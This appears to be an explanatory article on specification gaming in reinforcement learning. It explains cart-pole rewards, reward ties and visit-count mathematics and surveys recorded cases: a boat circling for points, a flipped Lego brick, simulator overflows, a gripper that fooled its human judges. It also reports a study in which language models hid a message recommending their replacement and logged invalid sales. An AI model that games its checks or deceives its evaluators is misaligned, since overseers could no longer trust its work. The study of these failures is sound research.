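# Specification gaming and proxy rewards in simple control tasks

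## Rewards, intended behaviour and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. A designer sets the task mainly by writing the rule that determines the rewards. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies this rule without achieving what the designer wanted. It occurs in many kinds of AI systems. Control tasks, in which the agent steers a cart or a simulated robot, are a good place to study it because the reward rule fits on a line or two and anyone can watch the resulting behaviour.

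### The cart-pole task

A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the cart rolls along a frictionless track. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The standard version is *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments. It follows a problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described.

At every step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. Together these make up the state, which is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next. The agent must then take one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a crude policy. In current research the policy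 is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers.

One attempt at the task is an episode. It begins with each of the four numbers at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole starts almost upright and almost still. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart goes more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track, or when 500 steps have passed. Reaching 500 steps is no failure, only the clock running out, and Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* accordingly separates "termination" from "truncation". (Gymnasium gives no unit for the track; a version of the task on Docs.rs gives metres. Another version, in OCaml's *package fehu*, sets the time step at 0.02, which in seconds makes a full episode ten seconds long.)

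The agent earns one point per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart is within 2.4 metres of the centre. The step that breaks a limit also earns a point, so the score for an episode is the number of steps it lasted, up to a maximum of 500. Gymnasium sets the pass mark at 475.

The sum of the rewards that a policy collects over an episode is its return. Many learning algorithms work with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

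G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. In cart-pole with γ = 0.99, a perfect episode has a discounted return of about 99.3, and an episode in which the pole falls at step 250 has a return of about 91.9, so a policy that balances the pole for only half the time still gets more than 92 per cent of the return.

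Gymnasium offers a second reward rule for the same task, which gives 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on a step that ends in failure. The designer wants the same behaviour under both rules, but the agent learns from a quite different signal. Without discounting, every episode in which the pole falls scores −1, whether it falls after 10 steps or after 490. With discounting, a failure at step K gives a return of −γ^(K − 1), which is closer to zero the later the failure, so the agent again gains by keeping the pole up longer.

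Training uses random numbers to choose the starting state, set the network's initial parameters and vary the agent's actions so that it explores. A computer generates these numbers from a formula, and the random seed is the number that starts the formula. Two training runs with identical code but different seeds can end in different policies.

Three of Gymnasium's simulated robots appear in this research almost as often as the cart. The Hopper, in *Hopper*, is a two-dimensional figure with a torso and one leg, and its task is to hop forward. The Walker, in *Walker2D*, has a second leg and has to walk. The Half-Cheetah, in *Half Cheetah*, is a two-dimensional animal with a front leg and a back leg, and its task is to run forward as fast as possible.

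### The task, the written reward and the learned behaviour

The Hopper's reward has three terms. The robot gets one point for each step on which it counts as "healthy", which mainly means that its torso is higher than 0.7 and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. It also gains its forward speed and loses a thousandth of the sum of its squared joint torques. No term refers to hopping, and a Hopper that stood still through all 1,000 steps of an episode would score about 1,000 points, against a pass mark of 3,800. The Half-Cheetah's reward has only two terms, forward speed and a penalty for effort. Its episodes never end early, so posture affects the score only through speed and effort.

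A reward like this is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the intended task during training. Designers rely on proxies partly because intentions are hard to write down, and it is easy to leave out conditions that seem obvious once stated. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of placing a red Lego block on a blue one. A rule that rewards the height of the red block's bottom face is too loose, since a robot arm can satisfy it by flipping the block over. A better rule also requires the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

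Another reason is that a reward for the final outcome alone may come too rarely for the agent to learn anything. Designers then add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose a designer wants the cart near the middle of the track and adds a bonus for every movement towards the centre. If movement away from the centre carries no penalty, the cart can collect the bonus indefinitely by rocking back and forth, much as a boat in the racing game Coast Runners circled to hit the same targets repeatedly. Designers can avoid this with a bonus of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s is the old state, s′ the new one and φ any function that assigns a number to each state. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. This is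 because the bonuses cancel in pairs, so their discounted sum over an episode of T steps is γᵀφ(last state) − φ(first state). If φ is zero wherever an episode ends, every policy gets the same total bonus from a given start.

A person can see at a glance whether a robot is hopping, but training may require far more judgments than anyone wants to make, so a designer may use a program that applies a fixed rule instead.

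The task the designer has in mind, the reward as written, and the behaviour that training produces are three separate things. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the first two explicit in small grid-shaped environments. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and scores how well it does what the designers want. In one environment, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step, and a box stands in the way. The short route pushes the box to a place from which it can't be pushed back, while the longer route leaves it where it can be. Only the performance function penalises the short route, by 5 or 10 points depending on where the box ends up.

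Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on these environments. With some tuning, both learned to maximise the visible reward quite well, but both scored poorly on the hidden function wherever the two functions differed. The researchers had expected this, and they grant that the test may look unfair because the agent has no access to the hidden function. They respond that real applications have the same structure, except that nobody has written the second function down. The 2026 cleaning study similarly built a known gap between proxy and true reward into its environment, which made it possible to measure exactly how far a remedy closed the gap.

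Cart-pole has no hidden function, but it is easy to supply one. A designer might want the pole upright and the cart nearly still around the middle of the track. The written reward covers the first aim loosely and the second hardly at all. A trained policy could hold the pole up while the cart drifts sideways from the centre at 20 centimetres per second. After ten seconds the cart would be two metres from the centre, still inside the limit, and the episode would end with the full 500 points. A policy that keeps the cart in the middle would get the same score.

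### The definition, and two ways of looking at it

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The earlier post *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) called it "a somewhat vague category" and reserved it for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a suboptimal solution. By that stricter standard, a cart that rocks to repeatedly collect a shaping bonus clearly qualifies, while the creeping cart is a borderline case.

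Whether specification gaming is a problem depends on what the task is for. People who develop learning algorithms use tasks such as cart-pole as benchmarks to test whether an algorithm can maximise whatever reward it gets. For that purpose, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, exploiting a loophole is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the stated objective. For someone who needs a real pole balanced or real blocks stacked, the same discovery is a failure of the task design.

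The two views differ more as algorithms improve. With a slightly faulty reward, a weak algorithm may behave as intended only because it never finds the loophole, while a stronger one may find an intricate solution that nobody had in mind. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can matter more as learning algorithms get better. Their reasoning seems sound, but they report no measurement of the effect.

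They also attribute these behaviours to misspecification rather than to a fault in the learning algorithm. This is a reasonable explanation for the Lego arm, because flipping the block was a much easier way to earn the reward than stacking it. It fits the creeping cart less well. The cart-pole rule allows both creeping and staying put without favouring creeping, and something else in the training process (the algorithm, the network's starting point, the seed) selects one of them. Fixing the reward would remove the problem, so the designer's rule is certainly part of the explanation, but it does not explain why the cart creeps in one run and stays put in another.

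### Neighbouring cases

Specification gaming is most easily confused with a failure to learn. In both cases the policy doesn't do what the designer intended, but a policy that games the specification still earns a high return. A cart-pole policy that pushes at random drops the pole early in the episode and earns a low return, so the reward correctly reflects its failure.

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with that function's inputs. In a cart-pole laboratory, a controller could do the first by overwriting the program that counts its points, and the second by jamming the angle sensor at zero while the pole lies flat on the track. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), adds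 another kind for rewards learned from people, in which the agent influences the people who give the feedback. None of this is possible in the standard simulated cart-pole, where the agent can only push the cart left or right. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can safely assume the agent cannot tamper with its reward inside a sealed simulator, but not when the agent acts in the world. They treat tampering as one of the problems that a solution to specification gaming must cover, so in their usage the two overlap.

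Goal misgeneralisation is harder to separate from specification gaming. The reward is right and the agent behaves well in training, but in new surroundings it competently pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intention exactly. In training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

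A cart-pole counterpart would reward the agent for balancing the pole beside a painted mark that stays at the centre of the track throughout training. If someone then moved the mark a metre to the left, the trained policy might still balance the pole flawlessly at the centre. If it dropped the pole, say because someone had tilted the track, Langosco and colleagues would call that a failure of capability generalisation. Unlike an agent that drops the pole, the misdirected agent keeps its skill, and they argue that this makes it potentially more dangerous, since it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

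*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general mechanism, in which two settings of a network may both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the network's initial values. The creeping cart and the parked cart are a similar case, except that they already behave differently in training and the reward does not reflect the difference.

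The distinction between a faulty specification and a misgeneralised goal is useful for asking what went wrong, but some cases fit both descriptions. The creeping cart leaves the track at step 600 if it runs past its ten-second limit. If the designer wanted the pole up for as long as possible, the specification may be at fault, because the 500-step limit was too short to capture that aim. Equally, the reward may have been right as far as it went, and the policy may have generalised badly to longer episodes. Shah and colleagues report a similar experiment, in which an agent on a grid collects apples for reward and can pick up shields, which earn no reward but protect it from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters are nearly always present, was tested for 200 steps and kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step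 episodes did not have this problem. Shah and colleagues class the failure as goal misgeneralisation. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and by that broad standard an episode that is too short, or a coin that never moves, also looks like a specification error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that a faulty specification and a misgeneralised goal can occur together, and also suggests that reward tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

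### Surprises the designer is glad to have

Some unexpected solutions are good. Suppose a designer expects the trained cart to stay nearly motionless, but it sways in a small, steady rhythm instead. If the swaying cart keeps its pole up through knocks that would make a motionless cart drop it, the designer will probably keep the swaying.

The famous example of a discovery made by optimisation is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, includes a recollection of the move by David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers. Go players learn to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned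 out to be brilliant. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both discoveries like this and exploits of faulty rewards.

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Perhaps this is because the distinction depends on what the designer intended as well as on the behaviour. In Go, the designers wanted little more than the written objective, winning under the rules, so an odd move that wins is welcome. In cart-pole, the same policy, with the same creeping cart and the same 500 points, is a complete success for someone comparing learning algorithms, a nuisance for someone who wants the cart parked, and an eventual failure for someone who plans to run it for an hour.

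It is easiest to decide whether a behaviour is specification gaming when the designer stated the intended behaviour before seeing the result. Someone who defines the task only afterwards can call almost any surprising behaviour a success or a hack. But designers can't realistically state everything in advance, because the details that cause problems are often ones they never thought of. In those cases, people have to judge after seeing the behaviour whether they would have ruled it out if they had thought of it.

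### "Reward hacking"

Authors disagree on how specification gaming relates to a second term, reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming" but shortly afterwards lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use reward hacking in a narrower, formal sense, for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

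Research on language models, which receive tasks as written instructions, divides the terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for the exploitation of faulty rewards during training and studies specification gaming as something models do afterwards, in deployment. The post *confusion around the term reward hacking*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes much the same distinction and recommends keeping the term for training. It argues that a model can cheat on a task in its instructions even if no faulty reward taught it to, so using one term for both can lead people to misdiagnose the cause. That risk is real for language models, but a cart-pole policy receives only four numbers at each step and no instructions, so the only objective it can game is the reward that trained it.

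## Recorded cases in simulated robots and games, and what they share

The creeping cart is an invented example, but researchers have recorded many real ones. *Specification gaming examples in AI* combined several older collections into one master list, and anyone can submit more examples. Krakovna and colleagues put its size at around 60 examples in April 2020, and it has since grown to include later cases. The seven cases below differ mainly in the source of the mismatch between reward and task: what the reward counted, the point at which the designer took a measurement, the simulator, or what a human judge could see.

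### Collecting the same points again

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) explains that OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect performance in the race.

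The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally, so a better learning algorithm would not have fixed the problem. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the agent was better at racing than people. Clark and Amodei don't say how they discovered the behaviour, but they probably noticed the fires and collisions by watching the agent play.

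Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, which was written for human players and not designed by anyone at the company. The score worked well enough for those players because nearly all of them wanted to finish the race anyway, but the agent was rewarded only for the score.

In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wrote the reward themselves. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They warn that this is less straightforward than it looks, because the agent has to solve both problems at once. According to the master list, the agent earned reward for staying upright and for making progress towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away from it, and it learned to ride in a circle.

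This is the same loophole as the rocking cart's. Suppose, for illustration, that each lap takes the bicycle from 50 metres to 30 metres from the goal and back. Each lap earns 20 metres' worth of progress, while riding straight to the goal earns 50 metres' worth once. Ignoring discounting and any reward for arriving, circling has earned more after three laps. A steady circle is also physically stable, so it helped earn the balancing part of the reward.

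### Measuring the wrong point

The original report of the flipped Lego block differs from the usual retelling. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack made no progress, so the researchers added shaping rewards for intermediate stages. In the published version, the agent earned 0.125 per step when its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

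The height rule is a proxy for grasping. Popov and colleagues explain in their table of rewards that such a height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". At some stage of the design, though, they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Turning the brick over raised that point, so the agent learned to flip the brick instead of picking it up.

The original reward was a rule with several terms, one of which contained a slip. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a reward for the height of the block's bottom face, which makes it sound as if someone had tried to define stacking and chosen a poor definition. Either would be a misspecified reward, but a slip in one term is weaker evidence that intentions are hard to put into words.

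Popov and colleagues found two other failures while designing the same reward. In one, the agent learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. The measurements were correct in the second case, but the arm had to pass through a period of low reward to reach a higher one. The researchers show examples of these failures on video. Their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

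Similar mistakes occur in evolutionary computing, where a program scores a population of candidate designs with a "fitness function" and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. The fitness function serves as the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers in this field. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, allowing both their bodies and their movements to evolve.

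Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, since a tower's centre of gravity is already high. He then scored creatures by the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, yet some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air.

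The second rule closed the loophole that Krcah knew about. It failed because it still measured the height of a single point, and a body that can take any shape has many ways to get a point off the ground. Karl Sims had the same problem in 1994. He scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motion, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. To prevent this, he let each creature settle before he started measuring.

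### Errors in the simulator

A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, so a calculation whose result is too large can "overflow" and give zero or an error instead of the right answer. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop it smoothly but quickly. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

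Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but evolution produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, this speed raised suspicion, which turned to the physics simulator when no bug turned up in the evolutionary program. The solutions were applying a force so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which meant no stress and therefore a perfect score. On a real ship, the same software would presumably have torn the aircraft apart.

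The Half-Cheetah broke its simulator in a similar way, but only after a much longer search. Its task was to run to the right as fast as possible, and the reward was forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm that learns to predict how the robot will move and plans its actions from those predictions. A person normally chooses such an algorithm's many settings by hand, including how many steps ahead to plan, but the researchers had a computer search for good ones.

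Most agents that learned the task did so by running, but some learned to cartwheel continuously, which was far faster. The best five agents under one tuning method reached returns of around 50,000 over 1,000 steps, an average speed of roughly 50 metres per second, while many of the fast runners scored around 10,000. Some cartwheeling agents went so fast that the numbers overflowed and the simulation failed. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, describe the simulator's log warning of an infinite or huge value and an unstable simulation.

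Cheetah agents learn to cartwheel by first stumbling and falling over, which initially earns less reward than running. The tuning method that found the fastest cartwheels trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst with modified copies of the best. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that can return an agent to an earlier saved version when its performance drops. This variant quickly stopped the agents from falling over, so they never discovered the cartwheel, and the whole population reliably learned to run fast. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so the difference in gait came from the search procedure.

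Whether the cartwheel counts as specification gaming depends on the intended goal. The Cheetah did move forward quickly, at least until the simulation failed numerically, and the task did not prohibit rolling. Lambert and colleagues call the solution exploitative, but they also welcome it as evidence that existing algorithms have more potential than people had thought. They also criticize their own field for competing on scores in this simulator when researchers care about real-world performance. The benchmark is therefore itself a proxy, and progress measured by it is open to gaming.

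### A human judge with a poor view

In the last case, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with a reward learned from human judgments instead of one written by hand. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then fits a function to many such choices, and the agent uses that function as its reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the clips lasted one to two seconds, and the paid judges took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. The method suits tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip.

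OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the human judges to estimate depth. They don't report changing how the agent learned.

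A policy can "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI puts it, without any intention to mislead. If some early movements happened to put the gripper in front of the object, and people preferred those clips, the fitted reward would have favoured that position and training would have made the policy seek it. A fitted reward can also fail when evaluators see the behaviour clearly. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward fitted only to early judgments could lead a Pong agent into endless rallies.

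### Five features, tested against the cases

The seven cases suggest a pattern. The designer picks a measure that works for ordinary behaviour but relies on an unstated assumption. The agent exploits that assumption to satisfy the measure in an easier way. The score looks fine, so people notice the problem only when they watch the agent. The table shows which parts of this pattern appear in each case.

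| Case | The measure tracked the goal on ordinary behaviour | The unintended behaviour was easier | The assumption was unwritten | The score gave no warning | Someone noticed by watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Yes | Unclear, but it paid better | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Bicycle | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, as far as total reward goes | Unclear |
| Lego brick | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Probably |
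| Jumping creatures | Yes, among bodies of similar height | Yes | Yes | No, some scores rose nearly tenfold | Yes |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the scores were suspiciously good | No |
| Half-Cheetah | Yes | No | Yes | No, the simulator failed | Partly |
| Gripper | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Not from the judges' original view |

The first feature fits every case, which was almost inevitable. Designers usually notice early when a measure fails on ordinary behaviour and drop it, so the recorded cases mostly involve measures that work on ordinary behaviour. Krcah's first rule comes closest to an exception, because a tall creature outscored a short one without moving.

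In all seven cases, the unintended behaviour was either easier than the intended behaviour or earned more reward. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome, which fits the toppling creatures and the flipped brick. In the Half-Cheetah case, running was the easy solution, and cartwheeling earned more reward but took a long search through lower-reward behaviour to find. Circling a lagoon and timing three targets also earned more than following a racecourse, and isn't obviously easier. Because the description that covers all seven cases comes close to describing what any optimiser does, it offers little help in predicting the next one.

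The column on assumptions is too easy to fill, because anyone can name a broken assumption after a surprise, and the researchers rarely recorded their assumptions beforehand. Still, the idea is useful for simulator bugs, which can seem irrelevant to machines in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues argue that these bugs reflect a failure of abstraction, in which the designer's picture of the world leaves something out and the agent exploits it. They give the example of a traffic-optimising system whose designers assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

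The Lego brick is the clear exception in this column, because Popov and colleagues stated their assumption, at least by the time they published. The assumption is sensible if the height refers to the right part of the brick, but with the wrong reference point it was false. Writing an assumption down lets someone check it against the code, but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

The scores revealed more than accounts of these cases usually suggest. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good, too soon. Krcah was surprised by a tenfold improvement before he knew the reason for it, and the Half-Cheetah's extraordinary returns came with an error message. The Lego score showed that the arm was not stacking, though it could not distinguish a flip from a grasp. At 0.25 per step, a flipped brick earns at most 37.5 over a 150-step episode, whereas Popov and colleagues associate returns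 above 100 with reliable stacking.

One simple check is therefore to investigate any score that beats expectations by a wide margin, but this catches only loopholes that score much higher than the intended behaviour. The boat's score was 20 per cent above the human average, which would have looked like an ordinary success on a benchmark of learning algorithms. No score threshold can distinguish the creeping cart from a parked one, because both get the same score.

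Direct observation played a smaller part in exposing these cases than the stories suggest. Only the account of the jumping creatures explicitly states that watching revealed the trick. People probably noticed what the boat and the brick were doing in the same way, since the researchers describe or show the behaviour in detail. An investigation of the simulator revealed Feldt's problem. In the gripper case, people were watching throughout, and the faulty reward was based on what they saw. An observer needs a view that the reward doesn't already depend on, such as a second camera or, for the gripper, a better sense of depth.

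### How far the evidence goes

These cases are good evidence that specification gaming happens under very different methods. Feldt and Krcah used evolution, Popov and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, Zhang and colleagues used planning with a learned model, and the gripper's reward came from people. The methods have little in common except that each searches for behaviour that scores well, so a quirk of one algorithm is unlikely to be responsible.

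The recorded cases are not evidence of how often specification gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. People sent in stories because the stories were surprising. The master list has the same problem, and according to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a burst of public attention brought in new submissions. The length of the list therefore depends partly on how many people have heard of it. More importantly, nobody has counted the training runs in which an equally careless reward produced what the designer wanted.

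Reporting bias can also lead to undercounting. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers often treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on without publishing. Most of the cases they collected had circulated only by word of mouth. Dull cases are probably the least likely to be listed, because a cart that ends an episode two metres from where it started is not an interesting story, and the master list asks for clear hacks. So the catalogues probably exaggerate how dramatic specification gaming usually is, and they may well understate how common the undramatic kind is. Lehman and colleagues believe that digital evolution most often surprises its practitioners because they selected for something other than what they intended. They are well placed to judge, but this is an impression rather than a count.

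Estimating how often specification gaming happens would require a fixed set of tasks, rewards written by people who weren't trying to cause failures, and a record of the behaviour in every run, including those where nothing unusual happened. Popov and colleagues provide some of this information by reporting three failures in the design of a single reward. They trained ten agents for each condition but don't say how many flipped the brick.

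### The same pattern in language models

For language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* measures how often gaming occurs. It tests models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings, each with a built-in way to score well by doing the wrong thing. Two are sets of programming problems, one easy and one hard, in which one of the tests expects an incorrect answer. In a data-entry setting, the file that should describe one of the tasks is empty, and the checking program accepts almost anything in the right format. The other five involve no coding: a customer-service agent can withhold its feedback link from angry customers, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it, a sales agent can log invalid sales to meet its quota, and two multiple-choice settings attach a high score to a wrong answer or a harmful action. Every model gamed the task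 at least some of the time in most settings. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning did so 32 to 170 per cent more often. The data-entry setting closely resembles the robot cases, because a correctly formatted answer is normally a real one, inventing an answer is easier than reporting the problem, and the score is high either way. The multiple-choice settings fit less well, since the prompt states which bad choice will score. Because the researchers planted every loophole, the rates apply to tasks known to be faulty and do not show how many ordinary tasks are. Telling the models not to use the specific loophole brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but made much less difference in the programming ones.

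## How policies that behave differently can earn the same reward

The boat in CoastRunners and the cartwheeling Half-Cheetah earned more reward than they would have for the behaviour their designers intended, which explains why training favoured them. The creeping cart, however, earns exactly the same reward as a parked cart. Two policies form a reward tie when they behave differently but have equal, or nearly equal, return under a proxy reward. The reward alone can't explain which of the two an agent learns.

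### Two carts with the same score

In the invented example, the cart drifts to the right at 0.2 metres per second. At the end of a standard episode of 500 steps, it is 2 metres from the centre and still on the track. It earns one point on every step, as the parked cart does, so the two have the same return even with discounting.

On a frictionless track, balancing a pole on a steadily drifting cart is no harder than balancing it on a stationary one, because the physics is the same. If a policy that keeps the cart still by correcting its speed treated 0.2 metres per second as zero, it would let the cart drift at that speed and balance the pole equally well.

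A designer who wants the cart parked could lengthen the episode. With 1,000 steps, the drifting cart runs off the track near step 600 and scores about 600, while the parked cart scores 1,000. But a cart that drifts at half the speed stays on the track for all 1,000 steps, and a cart that reverses before reaching each end can stay on the track for an episode of any length.

Another repair is to subtract 0.1 points per step for every metre between the cart and the centre. The drifting cart is 1 metre away on average, so it loses about 50 points and scores 450. The agent has to push left or right on every step, so no cart can stay perfectly still, but one that trembles within a centimetre of the centre loses at most half a point per episode. This difference is large enough to affect training. The trembling could wear out a real motor, however, and the penalty does little to discourage it. There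 are also new ties at 450 points, for example between carts that drift right, drift left, or quickly move a metre to one side and stay there.

Making the penalty ten times larger would widen these gaps, but it would also make the reward negative for any step spent more than a metre from the centre. A cart stuck there could then improve its score by dropping the pole to end the episode. At 0.1 points per metre, ending the episode early can't improve the score, because a step still earns 0.76 points even at the edge of the track. Each change to the reward removes one tie between policies and leaves others, and the designer has to think of a tie before removing it.

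### Visit counts

The general reason for ties is that a return is a single number, while a policy's behaviour takes a great many numbers to describe. To make this exact, suppose there are finitely many states, perhaps because someone has divided the cart's possible positions, speeds and angles into small ranges. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. With discounting, later visits count for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return in terms of these counts:

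return = the sum, over every state s and action a, of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the visit count. The formula works like a shopping bill. The rewards are the prices, the visit counts are the quantities, and many different baskets come to the same total. (Skalse and colleagues use the formula to study hackable pairs, in which some change of policy raises the return of one reward and lowers that of the other. In a tie, the proxy's return stays the same.)

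The visit counts preserve almost all the information about how a policy behaves. Dividing F(s, a) by the total count for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses this one-to-one correspondence to measure how differently two policies behave. The correspondence fails only in states the policy never visits, where the counts are all zero and the policy could do anything. So if two policies behave differently in a state they both visit, their visit counts differ, and the difference disappears only when the formula adds everything up.

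With S reachable states and A actions, there are S × A visit counts, but they can't all vary freely, because an agent can only act in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. This gives one equation for each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that the counts can therefore vary in S × A − S, or S(A − 1), dimensions. Fixing the return adds just one more equation. Dividing each of cart-pole's four numbers into ten ranges gives up to 10,000 states with two actions each, so the visit counts can vary in up to 10,000 dimensions. Among policies with the same return, they can still vary in up to 9,999.

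Karwowski and colleagues illustrate their result with two states and two actions, and an example that size can be worked out by hand. Suppose a cart starts on the left half of a track and at each step either stays on its half or crosses to the other. Staying earns one point and crossing earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted visit counts of any policy add up to 10.

| Policy | Visits on the left | Visits on the right | Return |
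|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cross once, then stay | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| On the left, stay 94.5 per cent of the time; on the right, cross straight back | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Always cross | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 |

The two policies in the middle rows both earn a return of 9, although one spends nearly all its time on the right and the other nearly all its time on the left. Between them is a continuous range of policies that also earn 9 and cover every split of time between these two extremes.

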